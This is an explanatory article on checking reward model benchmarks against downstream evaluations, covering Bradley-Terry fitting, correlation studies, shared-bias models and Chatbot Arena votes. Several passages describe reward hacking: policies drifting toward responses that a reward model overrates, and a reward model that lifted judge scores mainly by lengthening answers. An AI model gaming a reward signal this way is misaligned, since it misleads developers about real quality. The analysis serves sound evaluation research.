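# Downstream evaluations as a check on reward model benchmarks: when agreement validates and when it reflects shared bias

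## What it means to validate a reward model benchmark

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use reward models as a cheaper substitute for human judgment when they train a language model or choose among its outputs. A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and labelled responses on which researchers score and rank reward models. Validating the benchmark means checking that the reward models it ranks highly also lead to better language model outputs when developers use them. The usual evidence is a correlation between benchmark scores and the results of a "downstream" evaluation of those outputs. It is hard to tell how much this correlation proves, because the downstream evaluation has errors of its own.

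### Reward models and benchmark accuracy

The raw material for a reward model is a pile of comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal response from scratch. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard construction. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its final output layer with one that returns a single number, and fit the result to the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests that dates from 1952:

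$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a gap in scores into a probability. The predicted probability that annotators prefer $y_1$ is 50% when the gap is zero, about 73% when it is one, and about 88% when it is two. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on gaps, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. Raw scores from two different reward models are therefore not comparable, so benchmarks are based on how each model orders responses.

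The usual summary is accuracy. Each benchmark item has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and one or more worse responses $y^-_1, \dots, y^-_K$. In the notation of Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, the accuracy of a reward model on a set $S$ of such items is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(r; S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{S} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r(x, y^-_k) < r(x, y^+)\Big]$$

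or in words, the share of items on which the preferred response gets the top score. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, has one worse response per item, so random guessing scores 50%. Its successor, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built mostly from previously unused human prompts, generally has three, which lowers the guessing rate to 25% and leaves more room between a guess and a good model.

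### What the benchmark has to predict

People build reward models to improve a language model, called the policy, rather than to rank benchmark responses. A reward model can do this in two main ways, by selecting among the policy's outputs or by helping to train the policy.

Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

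Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, changes the policy itself. The best-known algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and small updates make high-scoring responses more likely. The objective usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

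$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without a penalty, the policy can shift toward responses that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective. The optimal policy for that objective has a closed form, so the difference in reward between two responses can be written as a difference in their log-probabilities relative to the reference policy. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a training loss on pairs that favors raising the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference, by more than that of the other response. DPO needs no separate reward model, but developers can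 use one to choose the pairs, and "RLHF" here includes that case.

### Why anyone checks, and how

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that the "ultimate test" of a reward model is whether the language model is good after RLHF. Running this test on every candidate is prohibitively expensive, they note, because each one requires training and evaluating a new language model. A benchmark takes minutes, but it is useful only if its scores predict the results after RLHF. They don't always do so. Among the top reward models they tested, Frick and colleagues found that higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF.

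The check itself goes as follows.

1. Collect several reward models, preferably with a wide range of abilities.
2. Score each one on the benchmark.
3. Use each one to select outputs from the same policy, or to train a copy of it, with everything else held fixed.
4. Score the resulting outputs with some downstream evaluation, the outcome measure.
5. Correlate the two columns of scores across reward models.

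The number from the last step is the validation correlation. Researchers report it as either a Pearson coefficient, which uses the scores themselves, or a Spearman coefficient, which uses only their ranks. Both range from −1 to 1. The following invented example uses five reward models and best-of-16 sampling. The outcome is the share of prompts on which the selected response beats a random response from the same policy, so 50% means selection gave no improvement.

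| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Win rate of selected responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 51 |
| B | 70 | 58 |
| C | 78 | 55 |
| D | 84 | 64 |
| E | 86 | 57 |

A developer who picked the benchmark's top scorer, E, would get a win rate of 57% and miss D, which has a win rate of 64%. This happens even though the Pearson correlation is 0.69 and the Spearman correlation is 0.50, which most people would call a decent result for the benchmark. Much of the correlation also comes from A, which is bad at everything and which developers can usually reject without help. Without A, the Pearson coefficient falls to 0.30.

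*R-Align* (2026) evaluates generative reward models, which write a rationale before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, their accuracies all fell between about 73% and 76%, and the correlation between accuracy and performance after RLHF was only 0.37.

Malik and colleagues validated a reward model benchmark by having one policy generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven downstream test suites and letting 113 reward models select among them. The Pearson correlation between benchmark score and average downstream result was 0.87. They did not use a stronger model as the policy because stronger models got so many of their 16 attempts right that selecting among them made little difference.

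The benchmark was less informative about PPO. Across 17 reward models, it identified the very bad ones but did little to distinguish among the rest. Nine decent models had benchmark scores from about 50 to 68, yet the policies trained with them all scored within 1.2 points of each other. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were also the three best at best-of-N selection, but under PPO they barely improved on the starting policy's average of 54.1, reaching 54.5 to 56.4. Malik and colleagues attribute this to those three having descended from a different fine-tuned model than the policy did. A claim that a benchmark is validated is therefore incomplete unless it names the use, because a benchmark can predict best-of-N results well and RLHF results badly.

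Checks on fewer reward models are also common. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that adapt to individual users, reports Spearman correlations of 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, the highest among the three benchmarks it compares. Every Spearman value in that comparison is a multiple of 1/35, as one would expect if the sample had only six reward models.

### What happens when the truth is known

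All of these checks depend on an outcome measure that might itself be wrong. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by simulating the true preference. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B on the same comparisons, but flipped the labels on a different share of the pairs for each model. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which gives 90 pairings.

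For each pairing, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench items against the stand-in truth. They then optimised a policy against the proxy, using best-of-N with N at 1,280 and PPO with no drift penalty. The outcome measure was the gain in true reward from optimising the proxy, divided by the gain from optimising the true reward directly with identical settings. A value of 1 means that both raised true reward by the same amount.

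| Accuracy against outcome | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PPO | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Wen and colleagues call this a "weak positive correlation". "Weak" seems to understate a correlation of 0.75, though the exact figure is only a rough guide, since an appendix run of PPO, also without a penalty, gave a Spearman coefficient of 0.48. Their caution is justified because proxies with nearly the same accuracy produced policies of quite different quality, so a small lead on the benchmark was little help in choosing a reward model. The match between benchmark and use also mattered. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on maths, but only 0.15 with PPO results on maths.

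Equal accuracy can lead to unequal outcomes because a reward model's errors have a pattern, and optimisation favours the responses they overrate. Suppose instead that a proxy is the true reward plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Accuracy then determines how much of the proxy reward gained by selection is real. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, accuracy is 75%, and half of each point gained is real. Wen and colleagues compared this prediction with their best-of-N runs and found outliers. In some pairings the true reward held up as selection became more intense, while in others with similar accuracy it declined, a difference that independent noise can't produce.

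Shang and colleagues give part of the reason in the case of PPO-style training methods. In their analysis, a response generally gains probability only if its reward is above the policy's current average, and it gains faster if the policy already produces it often. Accuracy counts all errors as equally bad, but a reward model that misorders two poor responses, both below that average, does almost no harm. Some errors even help, because scoring a mediocre response too low can keep the policy from getting stuck on it.

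Shang and colleagues then ran a test much like Wen's, with 13 reward models and four small policies, using another reward model's scores as the true reward. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, even after they adjusted accuracy to ignore the harmless errors. This is much worse than Wen's result. One likely cause is that Wen's ten models differed only in the amount of label noise, while Shang and colleagues chose models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, which can be wrong in different ways.

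Both studies are limited because their "truth" is another reward model, which may be simpler than human preference. Still, they show that accuracy can be an imprecise predictor of results even when the outcome measure is perfect by construction.

### The missing column

Outside a simulation, researchers have to choose an outcome measure, and there are three main kinds. The first is human votes, as on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The second is model judges, language models that grade responses or pick the better of two, as in AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The third is checkable tasks, where a program compares a maths answer with the known solution or runs unit tests on code. Some researchers settle for a rougher measure. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for reward models in counselling dialogue, checks its rankings against BERTScore, which measures how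 closely a text resembles a reference text. The paper acknowledges that this surface-level metric does not fully capture whether a response is therapeutically appropriate.

None of these measures quality directly. Liu and colleagues treat the quality of a response as latent, meaning that it can only be inferred from the comparisons people make. A full validation table would need a third column for the responses' true quality, which nobody can fill in.

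When a benchmark and an outcome measure agree, reward models with higher benchmark scores may lead to better responses, which the outcome measure detects. Alternatively, scores on both may rise with some feature unrelated to quality, and the reward models may differ in how strongly they favour it. The second explanation is plausible. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a 7-billion-parameter reward model that appeared to raise scores on Arena-Hard, a test with a model judge, mainly by making responses longer. If the preferred responses in a benchmark had also tended to be longer, that reward model would have done well on both the benchmark and Arena-Hard, and its scores would have counted as evidence that the benchmark was valid.

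## How a bias shared by two measures produces agreement between them

A small mathematical model shows how much agreement between two measures a shared bias, such as a preference for longer responses, can produce. It also implies that the benchmark with the highest validation correlation may not be the best measure of quality.

### One quality, one style

Give each reward model two numbers. The first, $q$, is how much it improves the true quality of the policy's outputs. The second, $s$, is how strongly it pushes those outputs towards some irrelevant style. Across reward models, both numbers have a variance of one, and they are independent, so a reward model's style tendency gives no hint about how good it is. The outcome measure mixes the two in equal parts:

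$$D = q + s$$

Now take three benchmarks. One measures only $q$, one measures only $s$, and one measures $q + s$. A correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. The variances of independent quantities add, so $D$ has a variance of 2, and

$$\mathrm{corr}(q, D) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1}\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71, \qquad \mathrm{corr}(s, D) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1}\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71, \qquad \mathrm{corr}(q+s, D) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2}\sqrt{2}} = 1.00$$

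A researcher who has only $D$ can't tell the pure quality benchmark from the pure style benchmark. Both have a correlation of 0.71 with $D$, close to the best-of-N figure that Wen and colleagues found when they knew the true reward. The mixed benchmark correlates perfectly with $D$, although its correlation with true quality is only 0.71.

So anyone who tunes a benchmark to agree with $D$ will end up at $q + s$. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) did this kind of tuning in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*. They learned a weight for each question in a set of language model benchmarks, so that the weighted total would reproduce a target ranking of the models based on reward models' scores. For language models with 70 billion parameters or more, the rank correlation with one such target rose from 0.15 to 0.71. But if the reward model behind the target overrated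 some style, the fitting would also have put weight on any questions whose results tracked that style.

### A second outcome measure with a different bias

Another outcome measure is $V = q + t$, where the bias $t$ is unrelated to both $q$ and $s$ and also has a variance of one. The last column of the table uses the average of $D$ and $V$ as a single score.

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with D | Correlation with V | Correlation with the average of D and V |
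|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Style only | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Quality and style | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

$D$ and $V$ have only quality in common, so agreement with $D$ that comes from style doesn't carry over to $V$. Agreement with $V$ is lower than with $D$ for the style benchmark, where it drops to zero, and for the mixed benchmark, where it drops to 0.50. It is unchanged for the quality benchmark.

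Averaging the two outcome measures hides the mixed benchmark's drop from 1.00 to 0.50, which was the warning sign. The average, $q + \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}t$, still contains enough style to put the mixed benchmark first again, by 0.87 to 0.82. Averaging over more measures eventually corrects this. With three, each with its own unrelated bias, the quality benchmark leads by 0.87 to 0.82.

The catch is that each added measure has to bring a new bias, and adding more model judges may not do that. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The standard formula for the effective number of independent judges gives

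$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

which matches the figure they report. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited supply of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The dependence was stronger still among the accurate frontier judges, including judges from different providers. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a panel of nine at between 2.0 and 2.4 effective votes, and its best single judge did better than the whole panel.

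Keeping the two correlations separate can also fail. Suppose a benchmark has both biases and measures $q + s + t$. It correlates at 0.82 with both $D$ and $V$, and so beats the pure quality benchmark on both. The outcome measures need to differ from each other, and at least one of them also needs a bias that the benchmark lacks.

Human ratings are the obvious candidate for $V$ when a model judge supplies $D$. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies the same logic to tests of language models' personality traits. Its main criterion is human ratings of 300 responses. Model judges rated all 2,500 responses, but the study treats their ratings as secondary because the judges' biases may correlate with those of the models under test.

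Human errors may be related to the judges' errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people asked for a preference sometimes give a "non-attitude", an answer with no stable preference behind it. If a model judge reproduces those answers, it will agree closely with humans, but that agreement does not validate the judge. The paper therefore recommends that validation studies distinguish genuine shared assessment from shared invalidity.

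### When a bias inflates agreement

Let the benchmark be $B = q + bs$ and the outcome measure $D = q + ds$, and let $v$ be the variance of $s$ across the reward models in the sample. Then

$$\mathrm{corr}(B, D) = \frac{1 + bdv}{\sqrt{(1 + b^2 v)(1 + d^2 v)}}$$

A bias can inflate this correlation only if it enters both measures. If only the outcome measure has it ($b = 0$, $d = 1$, $v = 1$), the correlation falls from 1.00 to 0.71. An unbiased benchmark therefore looks worse against a biased outcome measure than a benchmark with the same bias does.

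The bias must also have the same sign in both measures. Suppose the preferred responses in a benchmark tend to be concise, while the judge behind the outcome measure favours long ones ($b = 1$, $d = -1$). The two measures then have zero correlation with each other, even though each has a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. A researcher would probably make the mistake of discarding the benchmark.

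Finally, the bias has to vary between reward models. If it doesn't, $v = 0$ and the terms in $b$ and $d$ vanish. A judge that adds half a point to every response doesn't change any correlation, and neither does a judge that overrates bulleted lists if every policy writes equally many of them. Whether the bias varies depends on the sample of reward models as much as on the two measures, so the same benchmark and outcome measure can give a fair validation with one set of reward models and an inflated one with another.

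The design of an evaluation can also turn a harmless bias into a harmful one. A judge that prefers whichever response comes second does not systematically favor any model if every model appears equally often in each position. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) reports that in data from MT-Bench, one model appeared second far more often than first, and another the reverse. A preference for the second position would help the model that usually appeared second and hurt the other. The size of this effect is unclear, because the paper's interval for the average position effect includes zero.

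### Random noise works the other way

Random error in either measure lowers a correlation. The derivation in Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, takes two lines. Let each observed value be a true value plus an error, and let the errors be uncorrelated with each other and with the true values. The errors then add nothing to the covariance, but they do increase both standard deviations, so the ratio shrinks. In modern notation,

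$$r_{\mathrm{observed}} = r_{\mathrm{true}} \sqrt{R_B R_D}$$

where $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of each one's variance that isn't noise. This shrinkage is called attenuation. If the true correlation is 0.90 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the observed correlation is about 0.62.

Unlike noise, a shared bias affects the covariance between the two measures as well as their variances. Scoring each reward model on more prompts averages out noise and raises reliability. Adding more reward models gives a steadier estimate of the attenuated correlation but doesn't remove the attenuation. Neither step removes a shared bias. As Katoch and colleagues say of model judges, more comparisons only narrow the confidence interval around a biased estimate.

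Reliability checks don't catch the problem, because a bias is repeatable. In the model above, half of the variance of $D$ comes from style, yet a researcher who measured $D$ twice would get identical scores and a reliability of 1.00. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model judges and found a similar pattern in two, both in production use, which had test–retest reliability above 0.95 and severe position bias.

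Researchers sometimes divide an observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_B R_D}$ to estimate what it would be without noise. Schumacker writes in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that this helps to tell whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two quantities are unrelated. The correction can't explain why a correlation is high. If the mixed benchmark and $D$ each had a reliability of 0.7, the correction would raise the observed correlation from 0.70 to 1.00, restoring the agreement due to style along with the rest.

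Shared errors are detectable when some trusted labels are available. Two measures with independent errors agree with each other less than either agrees with the truth. In the model, $q + s$ and $q + t$ each correlate at 0.71 with quality but at 0.50 with each other, which is the product of those two correlations. When two measures agree with each other more than with trusted labels, independent errors are a poor explanation.

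*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found this pattern between language model judges and another kind of automated judge, which the paper calls a decision model. Each kind agreed with the other more than with the human labels, and the language model judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper's evidence doesn't show why, but possible causes include overly literal reading, a reluctance to award top marks, shared training, and disagreement among the human raters. Such disagreement is a problem for the test itself, since noisy labels also lower a judge's agreement with them.

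### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychological tests have the same problem. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) describe every test as a "trait-method unit", so a score reflects both the trait the test is supposed to measure and the method used to measure it. Two tests of different traits can correlate just because both use, for example, ratings by the same people.

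Campbell and Fiske ask for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that measures of the same trait agree when the methods are independent. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not correlate too highly with measures of things it should differ from. Agreement between very similar methods counts only as reliability, and they treat the difference between reliability and validity as one of degree.

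To check both kinds at once, a researcher measures at least two traits with at least two methods and tabulates all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method, and ideally more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.

Most of the published data that Campbell and Fiske collected failed their test. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In another study, attitudes towards one's father and one's boss correlated at 0.64 when both were measured by interview, which might have seemed to confirm a theory that people have a general attitude to authority. When the two attitudes were measured by different methods, they correlated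 at only 0.19 and 0.08, and measures of attitude towards the boss from the two methods correlated at −0.10.

A validation correlation for a reward model benchmark is a single cell of such a table, one trait measured by two methods. Campbell and Fiske warn that these cells are "uninterpretable in isolation from the total matrix". A fuller table might score reward models on maths and factual accuracy, both on the benchmark and downstream. The benchmark's maths score should then predict downstream maths better than it predicts downstream factual accuracy. If it predicts both equally well, it may be measuring general ability, or the two methods may share a bias. Campbell and Fiske think one can usually hope only for evidence of relative validity, meaning agreement specific to the trait beyond what the methods share.

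In the last year or so, researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) requires a set of benchmarks to meet both criteria before anyone claims that it measures a capability. For example, MATH and FrontierMath scores should correlate with each other and be distinguishable from scores on tests of something else. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that had saturated or had formatting problems, and asked what made two benchmarks rank the models alike.

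Two benchmarks might agree because they test the same concept, such as reasoning or refusal, or because they share a scoring format. Desai and colleagues ran a regression on benchmarks for three of the concepts, with three formats (multiple choice, exact match and a model judge). Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, and sharing a concept had one of 0.138. When they reduced format to whether a model judge did the scoring, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058. Knowing that a model judge scored both benchmarks was therefore more informative about their agreement than knowing that both were meant to measure the same concept.

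A bias shared among judges could explain this result, but benchmarks with a model judge also have open-ended answers in common, and some models may simply be better at those. Desai and colleagues add that their analysis doesn't account for a general ability that could raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Still, their method can identify tests that measure something distinct. For example, models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on tests of excessive refusal, as the designers of the latter intended.

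### Contaminated criteria and imperfect reference standards

Psychologists call the outcome used to validate a test the criterion. Criterion contamination occurs when the test itself, or something irrelevant that affects the test, influences the criterion. The textbook case is a supervisor who knows an employee's test score before rating the employee's work.

Campbell and Fiske's own data included a mild case of this problem. Trainee psychologists rated themselves and their teammates on 22 traits, and staff then rated the trainees after seeing both sets of ratings. Staff and teammates agreed most closely. For talkativeness, their agreement was 0.82, compared with 0.43 between teammates and the trainees themselves. Campbell and Fiske presume that the earlier ratings had little influence on staff, who had plenty of other evidence, and they offer further reasons for the gap, such as staff and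 teammates both observing from outside. But they mainly emphasize the comparison between teammates' ratings and self-ratings, the two sources they regarded as entirely separate. With reward models, the equivalent of the staff ratings would be an outcome measure whose judge also helped label the benchmark.

The same problem arises in medicine, where doctors evaluate new diagnostic tests against a reference standard that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the reference is right for 80% of patients. A perfect new test would agree with it on 80% of patients, so it would appear to be 80% accurate. A new test that is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the reference's, would agree on 68% ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$). A test that made exactly the same mistakes as the reference would agree on 100%. The perfect test would therefore score lower than a test that is wrong about one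 patient in five, just as the pure quality benchmark scores lower than the mixed one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents this by treating one model's answers to test questions as the reference and scoring other models against them. Each model used as a judge this way overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overstatement could be especially large for models from the judge's own provider. The paper recommends calibrating each pair of judge and model against known correct answers.

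### How far the assumptions hold

The numbers in the model depend on $q$ and $s$ being independent, which is doubtful. A company that trains a better reward model probably also has cleaner data and larger base models, which could also affect style. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between $q$ and $s$ across reward models, with $t$ still unrelated to both. The mixed benchmark's correlation with $D$ stays at 1.00 for every $\rho$, and the other correlations change as follows.

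| ρ | Quality or style benchmark with D | Quality benchmark with V | Style benchmark with V | Mixed benchmark with V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

At every value of $\rho$ in the table, $D$ fails to separate quality from style, while $V$ ranks the three benchmarks correctly. But the gaps on $V$ narrow as $\rho$ rises. At $\rho = 0.8$, the quality benchmark is at 0.71 and the mixed one at 0.67, a difference that a study with about a dozen reward models has little chance of detecting.

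In that case, the confusion is harmless for reward models like those in the sample, because the style benchmark tracks quality closely enough to be usable. It stops being harmless once someone trains a reward model that has much more of the style but no more of the quality, and a benchmark that gives credit for style encourages developers to do that. There seems to be no published estimate of $\rho$ across reward models.

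It may also be wrong to treat all of $s$ as irrelevant, since headings and a worked example can make an answer better. Campbell and Fiske observed that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to measure. For a reward model benchmark, someone has to decide how much formatting counts as quality before using the correlations to judge whether the benchmark is biased.

Equal variances are also a simplifying assumption. If the outcome measure gives style only a tenth of the weight it gives quality, its correlation is 0.995 with the quality benchmark and about 0.10 with the style benchmark, so a shared style bias is of little concern. This may sometimes be true of length. *Reliability without Validity* found a verbosity bias below 0.011 across its 21 judges, though it used a single set of instructions for comparing pairs. But Katoch and colleagues found a preference for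 longer responses in the MT-Bench data, with an estimate of 0.163 and an interval from 0.058 to 0.268. The two figures are on different scales and can't be compared directly, but the importance of $s$ evidently has to be established for each outcome measure.

The balance also depends on which reward models are in the sample. Among the strongest ones, quality varies less, but style may vary just as much. If the variance of $q$ falls to a quarter and that of $s$ stays at one, the quality benchmark's correlation with $D$ drops to 0.45 and the style benchmark's rises to 0.89. Campbell and Fiske considered this uneven narrowing a more serious hazard than a narrowing of all traits together. This is a problem for developers because they mostly choose among strong reward models.

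*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover $q$ statistically from the scores alone, for panels of model judges. Its model resembles the one above, with each judge's score depending on a hidden quality and on hidden confounders that affect several judges at once. For numerical scores, the method looks for the directions in which the judges' scores vary together and treats the strongest as quality. On one dataset of peer reviews, one of the remaining directions correlated at 0.49 with review length, which suggests that the method had found a real confounder.

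This version of the method cut average error on all six rating datasets tested, by up to 26.8% relative to majority voting. Results were mixed on datasets with binary labels. On one of them, this version was right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for plain averaging, though another version reached 70%.

The method makes its own independence assumption, that the hidden factors are unrelated or nearly so. It also assumes that quality is the strongest factor the judges share. When that is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to identify which factor is quality. *JABER* (2026) presents a method for checking labels produced jointly by people and models. It keeps both explanations of an agreement open, a correct label and a shared bias, and updates their probabilities as new judgments arrive.

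## Using human votes as the outcome measure

Human ratings are the usual check on a model judge, and their largest public source is Chatbot Arena. The site began as a research project at UC Berkeley, later operated as LMArena, and became Arena in January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. It has since claimed more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes in total. These votes are useful for validating a reward model benchmark because people do the judging, so a model judge's quirks can't directly inflate the correlation. But voters have quirks too, and their votes are slow and expensive to collect.

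### From votes to scores

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. Anyone can vote, and the company describes its voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users.

Voters choose their own prompts. In a sample of 16,038 votes that Frick and colleagues drew from the site in 2024, 55% of the prompts were in English and 16% involved maths. Arena classes about a third of all prompts as hard and 5.5% as expert-level, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The mix also changes over time. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats with a single model, where the prompts are longer and harder and more of them involve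 coding.

Arena turns votes into scores by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to them, with one strength $\theta$ for each language model instead of a reward for each response. It reports the strengths on the chess rating scale, where a model with a 10-point lead wins about 51.4% of votes and a model with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

The formula can use indirect evidence to predict the result between two models that no visitor has compared. Suppose A wins 75% of its votes against C (odds of 3 to 1) and B wins 60% of its votes against C (odds of 1.5 to 1). The formula then predicts that A will beat B at odds of 2 to 1, or 67% of the time. Because it gives each model a single number, it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

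Rankings can also be less accurate when some models are compared more often than others. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test in which researchers fitted several rating systems to part of two sets of votes and checked the rankings against win rates in the rest. Bradley-Terry could be accurate, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, worked better when the numbers were uneven. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, describes how votes are reweighted, which is meant to keep the scores unbiased however often each model appears.

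Known biases can enter the formula as extra terms:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta z)$$

Here $z$ describes some irrelevant feature of the comparison, and the fit estimates $\beta$, its effect on votes. When Arena began inserting comparisons into ordinary chats, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. The company added a term for each bias so that the biases would no longer affect the models' estimated strengths. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, had already used this method to control for answer length and markdown. The method works only for biases that someone has thought of and can measure.

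### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Only one large validation of a reward model benchmark seems to have used live votes. Frick and colleagues ran it in September 2024 for their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part of PPE measures how well reward models predict 16,038 Arena votes, and the other measures how well they pick out correct responses to 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers.

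Frick and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Arena. Nine reward models each scored all the responses. For every prompt, the researchers paired each reward model's top-scoring response, as the preferred one, with a response from a randomly chosen rank. They used the same random ranks for all nine reward models, then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with DPO.

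The nine resulting policies went onto Arena under anonymous labels, along with the untrained base model and two other Llama models. For six days, visitors compared these twelve models only with each other. They cast 12,190 votes, with about 2,000 involving each model. The table shows the results beside two measures of the reward models' accuracy. The hard-prompt figures come from LMArena's own account of the work, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*.

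| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on votes, hard prompts (%) | Accuracy on checkable answers (%) | Arena score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 69 | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 62 | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 60 | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 64 | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6 | 61 | 1189 (1181–1198) |
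| None (base model) | – | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 61 | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 56 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 63 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 61 | 1172 (1163–1180) |

Four of the nine policies scored below the base model. Their intervals all overlap with the base model's, so training did not clearly make them worse, but it brought no detectable gain. Only the top four have intervals entirely above the base model's. Even the largest differences are modest in votes. The best policy would beat the worst about 56% of the time and the base model about 55%.

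Frick and colleagues report that a reward model's accuracy on the human votes predicted these scores best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77 for PPE. Accuracy on checkable answers predicted them less well, and RewardBench correlated negatively with them. When they scored each reward model mainly on its weakest categories of prompt, the correlation for accuracy rose to 0.80. They argue that this is because a language model can exploit a reward model's weakness in any domain during training.

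PPE also tests whether a reward model ranks 20 well-known language models in the same order as the voters do, but success on this test had almost no correlation with the outcome. On hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking, the highest of the nine reward models. Yet its accuracy on individual pairs was the lowest of the nine, and the policy trained with it did no better than the base model. Ranking whole models averages over thousands of responses, so errors on individual responses can cancel out, but they remain in the individual choices that DPO trains on.

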